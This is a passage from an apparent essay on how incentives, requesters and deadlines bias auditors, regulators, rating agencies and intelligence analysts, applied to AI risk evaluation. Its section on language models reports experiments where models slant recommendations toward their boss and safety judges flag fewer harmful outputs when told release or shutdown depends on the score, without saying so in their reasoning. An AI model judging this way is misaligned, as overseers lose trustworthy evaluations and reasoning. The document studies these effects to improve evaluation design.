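*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which engineers could check the auditors' findings by measuring a factory's pollution again.

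Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

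Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years. Each of these plants was randomly assigned an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

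Late in the second year, the engineers also remeasured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares their readings with the auditors'. The last two rows cover particulates (fine solid matter in smoke) and count only readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
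| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference (false compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the auditors | 73% | 39% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only about a third as many violations as the engineers found. Their readings bunched just under the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Careless measurement would have scattered the errors in both directions. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 81%, although the particulate readings suggest that some auditors were still making up figures.

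Plants under the new system then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system, with nearly all of the improvement in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an honest audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate.

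Nine auditing firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so the reform did not succeed merely by attracting more honest or more skillful firms. Comparing a firm with itself is close to the ideal test for an evaluation team with a mixed record, though a firm could employ several audit teams and may have sent different people to different plants. The engineers' measurements also suggest that the same firms understated pollution less under the new system, but this evidence is weaker because the margin of error includes no change.

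### Why the reform cannot show which part worked

Every plant under the new system got all four parts, so the experiment cannot show what central payment would have done without the surprise visits, or the visits without central payment. Testing every combination of the parts would have required 16 versions of the system, with about 30 plants in each. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the parts separately.

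The researchers also expected some parts to fail if used alone. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money or hand some of it back to the plant. If engineers checked the readings but plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. If the researchers assigned auditors but left the price too low, the auditors could not afford to do the tests.

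Two clues bear on the separate parts of the reform, though neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to its earlier trend, just when accuracy bonuses began. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after engineers had recently remeasured one of their clients, even though the plants were still paying them. Both suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy helps regardless of who pays the auditors. Proposals to change who pays AI evaluators therefore can't count on results like Gujarat's unless they also include checks on the evaluators' work.

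### Pay or allegiance

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to separate the effect of money from the effect of working on someone's behalf. They first gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. They also valued the company somewhat more favorably, but the published statistics for that difference contradict each other, so it deserves little weight.

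An eight-point difference is modest, and the cases were hypothetical. The problems also had no clearly correct answers, so the investor's auditors may have been too strict. But the auditors' hypothetical employer affected their answers even though they had good reason to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction.

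In the second experiment, 112 members of the public negotiated the sale of a fictional company in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the researchers an estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if it was close to $14 million, the estimate of a panel of finance and accounting professors. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but each side put the effect at under $1 million. They apparently believed their slanted estimates, so asking them to be honest would not have removed the slant.

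The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some earned a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some only a small fee plus whatever future business their client chose to give them. Payment method made no significant difference to the private estimates, and even agents on a flat fee favored their clients. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent earned a flat fee. The bias was about the same whether agents chatted with their clients first or only exchanged paperwork. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, but that difference could have been due to chance.

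These experiments suggest that a flat fee may leave bias in place when the expert still works on behalf of an interested party. An AI developer that gives its evaluators fixed salaries has removed one incentive, but the evaluators still know whose product they are assessing. The results don't show that money is harmless. Each experiment had only 56 agents, in six groups, with a few dollars at stake, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could lose a client.

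### When an audience improves judgment

Expecting to explain a judgment can make it better or worse. In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability, in which participants know they will have to justify their conclusions. When people know what their audience thinks, they tend to move toward that view, much as the workers do in Prendergast's model. When they don't know, they can't do this, so they often look harder for weaknesses in their own reasoning and pay more attention to evidence that conflicts with their conclusions.

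In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most kinds of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people respect the audience, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. They also need to know about the audience before they make up their minds, because people who learn of it afterward tend to look for reasons why they were right.

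*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers (2011), applies this research to intelligence analysts. An analyst may answer to colleagues or superiors, whose views may be known or unknown and whose manner may be friendly or hostile. Testing every combination would be hard. Much of the underlying evidence comes from individuals doing short laboratory tasks, whereas real analysts work with the same superiors for years and can usually guess what they think.

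An AI company can keep its evaluators from learning whether the chief executive considers a particular danger serious until they have written down an estimate, although it can't hide its commercial interest in releasing the model. It could also tell them at the start that reviewers whose views they don't know will examine their reasoning. If reviewers appear only after the team has publicly committed to a rating, the team may defend the rating better without making it more accurate.

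### Language models with different bosses

Researchers can run thousands of trials on a language model while changing a single sentence. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) gave eight models the same facts about a fictional company and asked how much of a planned investment the company should cut. Two sentences in the instructions told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target, and cutting the investment could help reach it.

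Across 5,757 trials, So and Imas compared cases where projected profits just missed the target with cases where they just cleared it. When profits fell short, models reporting to the executive increased the recommended cut by 8.1% of the budget, and those reporting to the auditor increased it by 4.3%. The 3.8-point gap is the estimated effect of the reporting line, but it is small and could plausibly be chance. The gap widened slightly and became more certain when So and Imas combined the board and auditor groups. No such effect appeared for an equipment purchase that could not influence the bonus.

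A follow-up with four models gave a clearer result. Every model reported to the executive, and the bonus went either to that executive or to a colleague. The shortfall increased the recommended cut by 12.2 points when the bonus was the executive's and by 4.2 points when it was the colleague's.

After pilot tests, So and Imas chose the eight models to include some that they expected to respond and some that they did not. Three of the eight showed no clear response, and the set included older and smaller models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average is therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

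Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model estimated an account balance on behalf of a human auditor, and the evidence supported one figure. The partner in charge of the audit, a colleague, or the client's finance chief then sent a message disputing the estimate without new evidence. When the finance chief asked for a lower figure, which would have made the company look more profitable, the models gave way in only 2 of 371 trials.

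People inside the audit firm had more influence. When the partner asked for a higher, more cautious figure, the six OpenAI and Anthropic models raised their estimates in 25% of trials, compared with 4% when a message only asked them to confirm the estimate. These six almost never lowered an estimate when the partner asked, but two smaller open-weight models did so in about 90% of trials or more. A hint that the human auditor might get a job with the client made most models refer the matter to a senior colleague.

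This is good news about the newest models, but the task was fairly easy for them. Auditing standards explicitly rule out a client's opinion as evidence, and the documents supported a single figure. Nobody has such clear rules for judging how likely a novel AI system is to cause a catastrophe. Wang found that the models differed most where professional rules left room for judgment, which resembles what Murrie and colleagues found with the more subjective risk instrument. The pressure also came after the model had made its estimate, whereas an AI developer can shape a risk assessment from the first instruction.

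### Language models with different instructions

In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a language model the same summaries of statistical results and varied the instruction, asking for a neutral account, an honest one, a brutally critical one, or the strongest case that the results were meaningful. None of the instructions asked for a false statement. Another model compared each of the 480 reports with the correct interpretation.

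When the results showed a real effect, the model never drew a wrong conclusion under the neutral instruction, but it did in 29 of 30 reports under the brutally critical one. When the study was too small to settle the question, the model drew a wrong conclusion in all 30 reports when told to look for positive findings and in 21 of 30 when told to be critical. Surprisingly, when looking for positive findings, the model usually concluded too confidently that there was no effect, rather than inventing one. Uncertainty absorption can produce the same mistake in a risk report.

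When the summary plainly showed that something else caused an apparent effect, the model never got the conclusion wrong, whatever the instruction. The errors caused by requester framing therefore occurred mostly with particular combinations of instruction and evidence. The scoring has a weakness because the model used as judge may have its own biases.

An instruction can also affect which analysis a model runs. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) had AI agents test the same claims on the same data in nearly 5,000 runs. Some instructions called the claim implausible, and others openly encouraged the agent to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs that supported the claim differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset. The difference was much smaller between agents told only that the claim was plausible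 and agents told only that it was implausible.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a stronger effect of belief. Agents assigned opposing beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. The difference may come from how strongly the researchers worded the beliefs or the choice of questions. In both experiments, many slanted analyses used methods that a reviewer could defend, so a reviewer who sees only the final analysis may approve it without knowing how many others the agent could have chosen. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) describes a similar risk in summaries: a model assigned a lawyer's role may leave out facts that hurt its side.

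Requesters also sometimes say what a judgment will lead to. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. In some trials, they added a sentence saying that low scores would lead to the model that wrote the responses being retrained or shut down, or that high scores would lead to its release. In the most extreme result on one safety benchmark, mentioning release reduced the share of subtly harmful responses that one judge flagged from 33.1% to 23.3%. Most other shifts were smaller. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading the reasoning would probably not have revealed the problem.

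The experiment used older models and changed the stated consequences rather than the requester. Still, it suggests that developers who use models to grade safety tests could take the simple precaution of leaving the release decision out of the grading instructions. No model in these experiments judged a catastrophic risk for different requesters, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI risk reports.

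### From average effects to one AI risk report

Random assignment shows the average effect of an arrangement, but not why one expert reached a particular conclusion. In the study of professional auditors, if working for the company never made anyone stricter, then about 8 of every 29 approvals were due to the employer, so someone who blamed the employer for a particular approval would usually be wrong. In Gujarat, the new system removed about four-fifths of false compliance, so someone who blamed the old system for a particular false reading would usually be right.

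There is no such figure for AI risk judgments. If an investigator finds a lenient rating and a requester with a stake in the result, that stake may explain the leniency, but the investigator can't tell from these experiments whether the case is more like the accounting study or more like Gujarat.

Most of the experiments tested individuals, but teams write AI risk reports. Averaging nine people's estimates reduces their independent errors to about a third, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. A team with a single employer could therefore be more consistent than any of its members and just as biased. A team could also do better than its members if some of them have different loyalties or if colleagues challenge unsupported claims.

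The biggest difference from AI evaluation is that Gujarat's auditors already knew how to get the right answer. Their instruments worked, the legal limits were clear, and an engineer could repeat the measurement within weeks. Changing the incentives was enough to reveal most of the unreported violations. An outside evaluator can also repeat some tests of an AI model, but nobody can remeasure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Better incentives might make an evaluation team more willing to report a danger it has found, but would not by themselves help it detect a danger that its tests miss.

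## Statistics on when the same institutions err more

Some institutions make the same kind of judgment hundreds of times, so researchers can score the whole set and look for the conditions under which accuracy falls. These studies cover professionals doing their real jobs over several years and, unlike most case histories, don't start from a known failure. Their weakness is that the conditions aren't assigned at random. Hard questions, short deadlines and paying clients tend to occur together, and researchers have to separate their effects afterward.

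### Forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit

Intelligence agencies are best known for their failures, and they seldom measure how accurate their forecasts are. One exception is a division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for senior government officials. From March 2005 to December 2011, the division's 15 analysts, who covered the Middle East and Africa, assigned numerical probabilities to most of their forecasts. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports.

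In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by intelligence analysts, using experts from outside the analysts' division to establish what had happened. The analysts were on the right side of even odds 94% of the time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting the events' overall frequency. They were still on the wrong side about 90 times, and an investigator who collected only those forecasts could write a damning history of the unit.

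The analysts' stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by 12.7 percentage points, mainly because the analysts were underconfident and gave less extreme probabilities than their knowledge justified. Mandel and Barnes cut the gap to 4.6 points by making each probability more extreme, changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%, for example. The same rule changes every 10% to 0%, which does little harm to average accuracy across ordinary political events but would erase a warning of a 10% chance of catastrophe. Mandel and Barnes advise other organizations not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

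The analysts were less accurate on harder questions. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, they had assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 97% of the time on easier questions and about 91% on harder ones. They were also more underconfident on harder questions, by a median of 10.6 points compared with 4.4 on easier ones. This is unusual, because people normally become overconfident when problems get harder.

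The results for policy importance bear more directly on politicization. The analysts were just as good at telling events from non-events on the questions that mattered most to policymakers, but they were more underconfident, by a median of 7.1 points compared with 4.4 on less important questions. The effect remained after adjusting for difficulty. If the analysts had slanted their forecasts to please policymakers, one would expect the most damage on the important questions. However, importance is a poor proxy for a known preference, since Canadian ministers may have had no favored answer to most questions about African or Middle Eastern politics.

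Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their views to managers and several other skeptical audiences. This fits the laboratory findings on audiences, but they could not test it because every analyst was accountable in the same way. Managers also reviewed each forecast, so the scores reflect their review as well as the analysts' judgment. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* treats the caution as a problem, arguing that training warns analysts about overconfidence but almost ignores underconfidence, which may leave decision-makers with assessments too vague to use.

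The good scores do not seem to come from leaving out forecasts that were hard to score. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome, and analysts had worded another group too loosely to be given numbers. When Mandel and Barnes added each group back on unfavorable assumptions, the Brier score rose only to 0.090 and 0.097. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) then converted 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" into numbers, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. Skill was as good among the key judgments as among forecasts in general, although key judgments appear at the front of a report and are the ones managers and readers have most reason to dispute.

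An intelligence unit's ordinary output can be very accurate, even after several layers of review. The archive can't show how well the same unit would do on a question where its government badly wanted one answer, or on an event with no precedent.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Researchers can measure deadlines more easily than any other part of requester framing. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may be sold in the United States, charge companies fees for reviewing their products. In return, the FDA agreed to review drugs that promised a significant advance within six months and most others within 12 months (later 10). It had to meet these deadlines for nine drugs out of ten or risk losing fees that paid its staff.

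Approvals soon bunched up before the limit. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined approvals going back to 1950. Under the six-month limit, a drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month its chances had fallen almost twelvefold. Approvals showed no such peak before the law.

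Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that 14% of drugs approved in this rush near the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a label. The FDA said its own records of approval times were different. Its drug evaluation director, Janet Woodcock, dismissed the idea that deadlines affected safety and said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

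Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" black box warnings and said the FDA had missed a number of them too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, which shrank the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. A handful of overlooked warnings could change the result so much because these percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other.

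The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's priority status and how many earlier drugs treated the same condition. Approval in the last two months before the deadline multiplied the odds of a later black box warning by 3.3 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.9. Both estimates are imprecise, since the published standard errors imply ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

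FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and his co-authors Schick and Lanthier disputed this study as well, arguing in *Time Enough for Safety* that it left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained clear errors. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of the field, still describes the link between deadlines and decision quality as only potential.

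Another possible explanation is that the drugs approved just before the deadline were harder to judge. Reviewers may approve a clearly safe drug early and argue over a doubtful one until the last week, in which case the doubtful drug would have caused problems whatever the deadline. The 2012 study did not measure how doubtful the evidence looked to reviewers. However, its comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which took even longer to review. If slow reviews were simply a sign of dangerous drugs, those late approvals should have made the comparison group look worse. Directly comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved just after it would be a better test, though few drugs were approved just after it.

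Carpenter and colleagues propose that a rush to meet a deadline would cut short the late steps of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Those approved right before the deadline also seemed less likely to get a committee review than those approved at other times, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to consult advisers and that labels were rushed.

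The outcome measure also depends partly on the FDA's own later judgment, because the FDA helps decide which drugs get a black box warning. AI risk reports share this flaw. More safety problems do not prove that the deadlines were a mistake, because patients also got useful drugs sooner.

### One rating scale for different products

Rating agencies use letter grades to rate how likely a borrower is to default. The largest, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), have told regulators and Congress that a grade means much the same for every kind of debt. An A for a city should then carry about the same risk as an A for a company, so comparing how often borrowers with the same grade default can show whether an agency is right about one kind of debt and wrong about another.

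*Credit ratings across asset classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) checked this against Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. The table gives the main figures from the Review of Finance's summary of the paper. Structured finance means securities built by pooling many loans and selling claims on the payments in layers, with the top layer paid first. The accuracy ratio measures how well ratings sorted safer debt from riskier debt. Random ratings would score zero.

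| Type of debt | A-rated debt that defaulted | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal (sample only) | 0% | 0.44 |
| Sovereign | 0% | 0.36 |
| Corporate | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 |

Default rates for the same letter rating ranged from zero to more than one in four. The 27% figure probably reflects linked errors rather than thousands of separate mistakes. Many of these securities depended on American house prices, so one wrong assumption could make a great many of their ratings wrong at once. The differences in later upgrades and downgrades were largest in the crisis years of 2007 to 2010, though they also appeared at other times.

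One explanation is the agencies' financial incentives. The borrower or bank that issues the debt usually pays for the rating, and agencies earned the most from structured finance. In 2005 Moody's earned about two and a half times as much from it as from corporate bonds. Public finance, which brought in the least, got the strictest ratings. But structured finance was also the product agencies understood least, and they had little experience of how it would behave in a nationwide housing slump. A comparison across products can't separate the two explanations, and Cornaggia and colleagues attribute the pattern to both the agencies' incentives and differences in the underlying risks. They argue against one version of the unfamiliarity explanation, in which issuers of debt that is hard to assess shop around for the most favorable rating. Municipal and sovereign debt is also hard to assess, because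 accounting standards vary, but its ratings were the least inflated.

In 1974, S&P stopped charging investors for bond ratings and began charging issuers, as Moody's had done four years earlier. Because the product stayed the same, the switch makes it possible to isolate the effect of who pays. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where an agency had more to gain from a generous rating.

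Bonds were a familiar product in 1974, so unfamiliarity can't explain the change. Something else at S&P might have changed that year, but it would have had to affect only those bonds. The comparison also doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict when investors were paying.

From 2010, Indian regulators made credit rating agencies disclose when they sold other services to the companies they rated. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes research by Baghai and Becker, who found that an agency with such business rated a debt about 0.3 notches higher than an agency without it (a notch is the step from A to A-). The agency's clients also defaulted more often than other companies with the same grade, which suggests that the higher ratings didn't simply reflect better knowledge of the clients.

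A bias of a third of a notch is small, and it is hard to see how payment alone could turn a default rate of half a percent into 27% on ordinary debt. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, suggest that payment could affect ratings more on structured debt. They studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are layered claims on a pool of other debts. A leading agency often gave the top AAA grade to a larger part of a deal than its main model supported. These adjustments were largest for deals that did poorly in the model, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Such adjustments would also make good and bad deals harder to tell apart by their ratings, which might help explain the low accuracy ratio in the table.

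Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, come closest to separating the effect of payment from the effect of the product being rated. They compared two departments of a single agency. The ratings department graded new CDOs, and the surveillance department, which had different financial incentives, monitored them afterward. The ratings department made more favorable assumptions about the same CDOs, and those it treated most favorably were more likely to be downgraded later. Changes in the underlying loans, long gaps between the two departments' reports and the market collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference.

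Both departments faced the same unfamiliar product, so the gap between them is a fair estimate of how much incentives and role added to the error. It does not measure errors they had in common. If the surveillance department also underestimated how far house prices could fall, that part of the failure came from not understanding CDOs, and a department with better incentives and a better role would have made the same mistake.

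The ratings evidence suggests that payment inflated grades slightly on familiar debt and much more on CDOs, where the agency had wide discretion and no track record to constrain its grades.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Researchers who test a treatment usually measure many outcomes, and if they can choose the main one after seeing the data, they can often find one that improved. ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry that followed from a 1997 law, removed much of that choice by having researchers name the main outcome in advance.

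Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward.

None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all the later ones had. Registration and date therefore coincide exactly, and no statistical adjustment can separate them. Kaplan and Irvin went through the other things that might have changed:

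- Tougher comparisons don't explain the fall, because about 60% of trials in both periods tested the treatment against a placebo.
- Industry involvement should have pushed results the other way. Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials.
- A shortage of promising new drugs seems unlikely, since nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.
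- Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could account for some of the decline.
- The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The best evidence that registration lowered the share of positive trials is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the investigators had been free to make that measure the main outcome, the share of positive trials might have been much the same as before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin still decline to call registration the cause. A low success rate is also fairly normal for very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 favored the treatment on the main outcome.

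An AI evaluation team that runs dozens of tests can similarly decide afterward which of them matter. If the team writes down in advance what result would count as dangerous, a reader can at least see whether it later changed the standard.

### What it would take to score AI risk judgments

Mandel and Barnes list several reasons why intelligence agencies rarely score their own accuracy. Analysts seldom use numbers, nobody routinely tracks outcomes, clear guidance on scoring is recent, and some people may fear what the scores would show. Published AI risk reports share the first two problems, because they rate risks in words and the catastrophes they rate have not happened.

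Converting the words into numbers afterward is risky. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* discusses an attempt in which readers estimated the probabilities implied by American intelligence reports. Their estimates correlated strongly with their personal forecasts, so the scores may have measured the readers as much as the reports.

Comparing error rates also requires many judgments. Suppose one way of organizing evaluation leads to serious errors 5% of the time and another 15% of the time, the same gap as in the corrected drug figures. A researcher would need about 140 independent judgments under each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Anthropic's February report contained four ratings, so the comparison would take about 70 such reports, and ratings of successive models by the same staff are far from independent.

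Smaller claims would be easier to score. *Assessing estimative accuracy* argues that scoring intelligence estimates is more feasible than most people assume, and it counts judgments about present facts as well as predictions. Evaluation teams make many such judgments, for example that a model cannot finish a certain task, that outside testers will need more than a week to defeat a safeguard, or that the weapons filters are running wherever people can reach the model. The team could give each one a probability and a date for checking it, and the developer could keep the numbers internal, as the Canadian unit did. To learn how organization affects accuracy, the developer would also have to record who requested each judgment, who approved it, and what the team estimated before anyone else saw it.

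## American intelligence on Iraq: wrong on weapons, right on most other questions

When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, its intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear weapons program. The same agencies were mostly right in their judgments, made in the months before the war, about how the fighting would go, what would follow Saddam's fall, and whether Iraq was working with al-Qaida, the group behind the attacks of September 11, 2001.

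These judgments are too few for the statistical methods that work on bond ratings or drug approvals. But the public record is unusually detailed about who asked for them, who wrote them and what happened to them.

The director of central intelligence, who then headed all the American intelligence agencies, ordered a review of their work on Iraq from a group of former senior intelligence officers. *Collection and Analysis on Iraq* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) called the weapons analysis "wide of the mark" and the work on post-Saddam Iraq "particularly insightful". The reviewers had spent their careers in the agencies and may have been generous about the successes. Still, they looked at work on many Iraqi subjects, whereas the best-known inquiries started from the weapons failure.

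| | Weapons programs | Links to al-Qaida | Course of the war | Iraq after Saddam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was restarting its nuclear program | There had been contacts but no working relationship | How the war would develop and whether Iraqi forces would fight | Democracy would be slow and turbulent, with a significant chance of internal violence |
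| Outcome | No large stockpiles, and no nuclear effort after 1991 | No sign that Iraq had considered using al-Qaida | Largely as forecast | Insurgency and sectarian war |
| Type of evidence | Mostly technical, much of it from before late 1998 | Scattered reports of contacts, which analysts searched repeatedly | Not public | Little secret information, but deep regional knowledge |
| Who asked | Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee | Administration officials, many times | Not public | The intelligence officer in charge, with a State Department office as nominal customer |
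| Policymakers' known view | Iraq had the weapons | Iraq and al-Qaida were allies | The war would be short | The aftermath would go well |
| Use made of the answer | Support for the public case for war | Officials claimed more than analysts did | Not public | Little or none |

The only evidence on the course of the war is one approving sentence from Kerr and colleagues, so it is weak. The other three questions are much better documented.

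### Three weeks and three drafters

A national intelligence estimate is supposed to give the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint view. In September 2002, with Congress about to debate a war, Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one on Iraq's weapons, and the agencies produced it in three weeks. Three people drafted separate sections from a mixture of existing papers. According to Kerr and colleagues, this made it almost impossible to apply one standard of evidence throughout. The analysts who wrote the earlier papers usually draft such estimates too, so the process brought little fresh scrutiny.

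Most of the information was old. United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, and afterward the United States had no human source in the country who knew about the suspected weapons programs, according to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Paul Kerr, 2004), a journalist's account of the Senate committee's findings. (Richard Kerr, who led the review for the director of central intelligence, is a different person.) Analysts reasoned from Saddam's past behavior instead. He had used chemical weapons, hidden his programs and obstructed inspectors, so they thought he was probably still doing all this.

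The agencies were also determined not to miss a real weapons program again. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that it had been much closer. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, describes this discovery as a major influence on later assessments.

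The commission considered it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons. But the suspicion became a presumption, and without being ordered to, analysts in effect began demanding evidence that Iraq did not have them. Some then read contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, for example, most agencies concluded that they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for a bomb. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as tubes in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts treated the rocket explanation as a cover story, but postwar investigators found that it was the best explanation.

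The agencies' plans for gathering more information could not have corrected the mistake. Around the time of the estimate, a CIA-based weapons center published a detailed list of what analysts still needed to know about Iraq's programs. The center assumed that the programs existed, and nobody treated the gaps in knowledge as a reason to question that assumption.

The sources also looked more numerous than they were, because clandestine reports often described the same person in different ways. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that Iraq has a weapons program, and a report is twice as likely if Iraq has one as if it has none. Three independent reports raise the odds to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If all three come from one person repeating the same story, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. The president's daily intelligence briefings created a similar illusion by carrying a stream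 of articles that sometimes relied on a single source.

Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Defense Department officers passed on his reports without properly checking him, and CIA analysts gave them too much weight because the reports matched what the analysts already believed. Serious doubts about him emerged within the agencies after they issued the estimate, but never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove questionable material from a speech to the United Nations. Accepting a false claim and then failing to pass on a valid warning are both errors one would expect from reviewers who share an assumption and pass news upward one level at a time.

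Review also changed what analysts had concluded. The estimate described Iraq's drones as "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", but the Senate committee found that most analysts thought they were for conventional missions. The committee similarly criticized the flat statement that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons, which analysts could reasonably infer but did not know.

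The agencies made one correct weapons judgment, that Iraq had deployed missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. They made it in the same document, under the same deadline and for the same audience as the false ones.

### Dissent from inside a policy department

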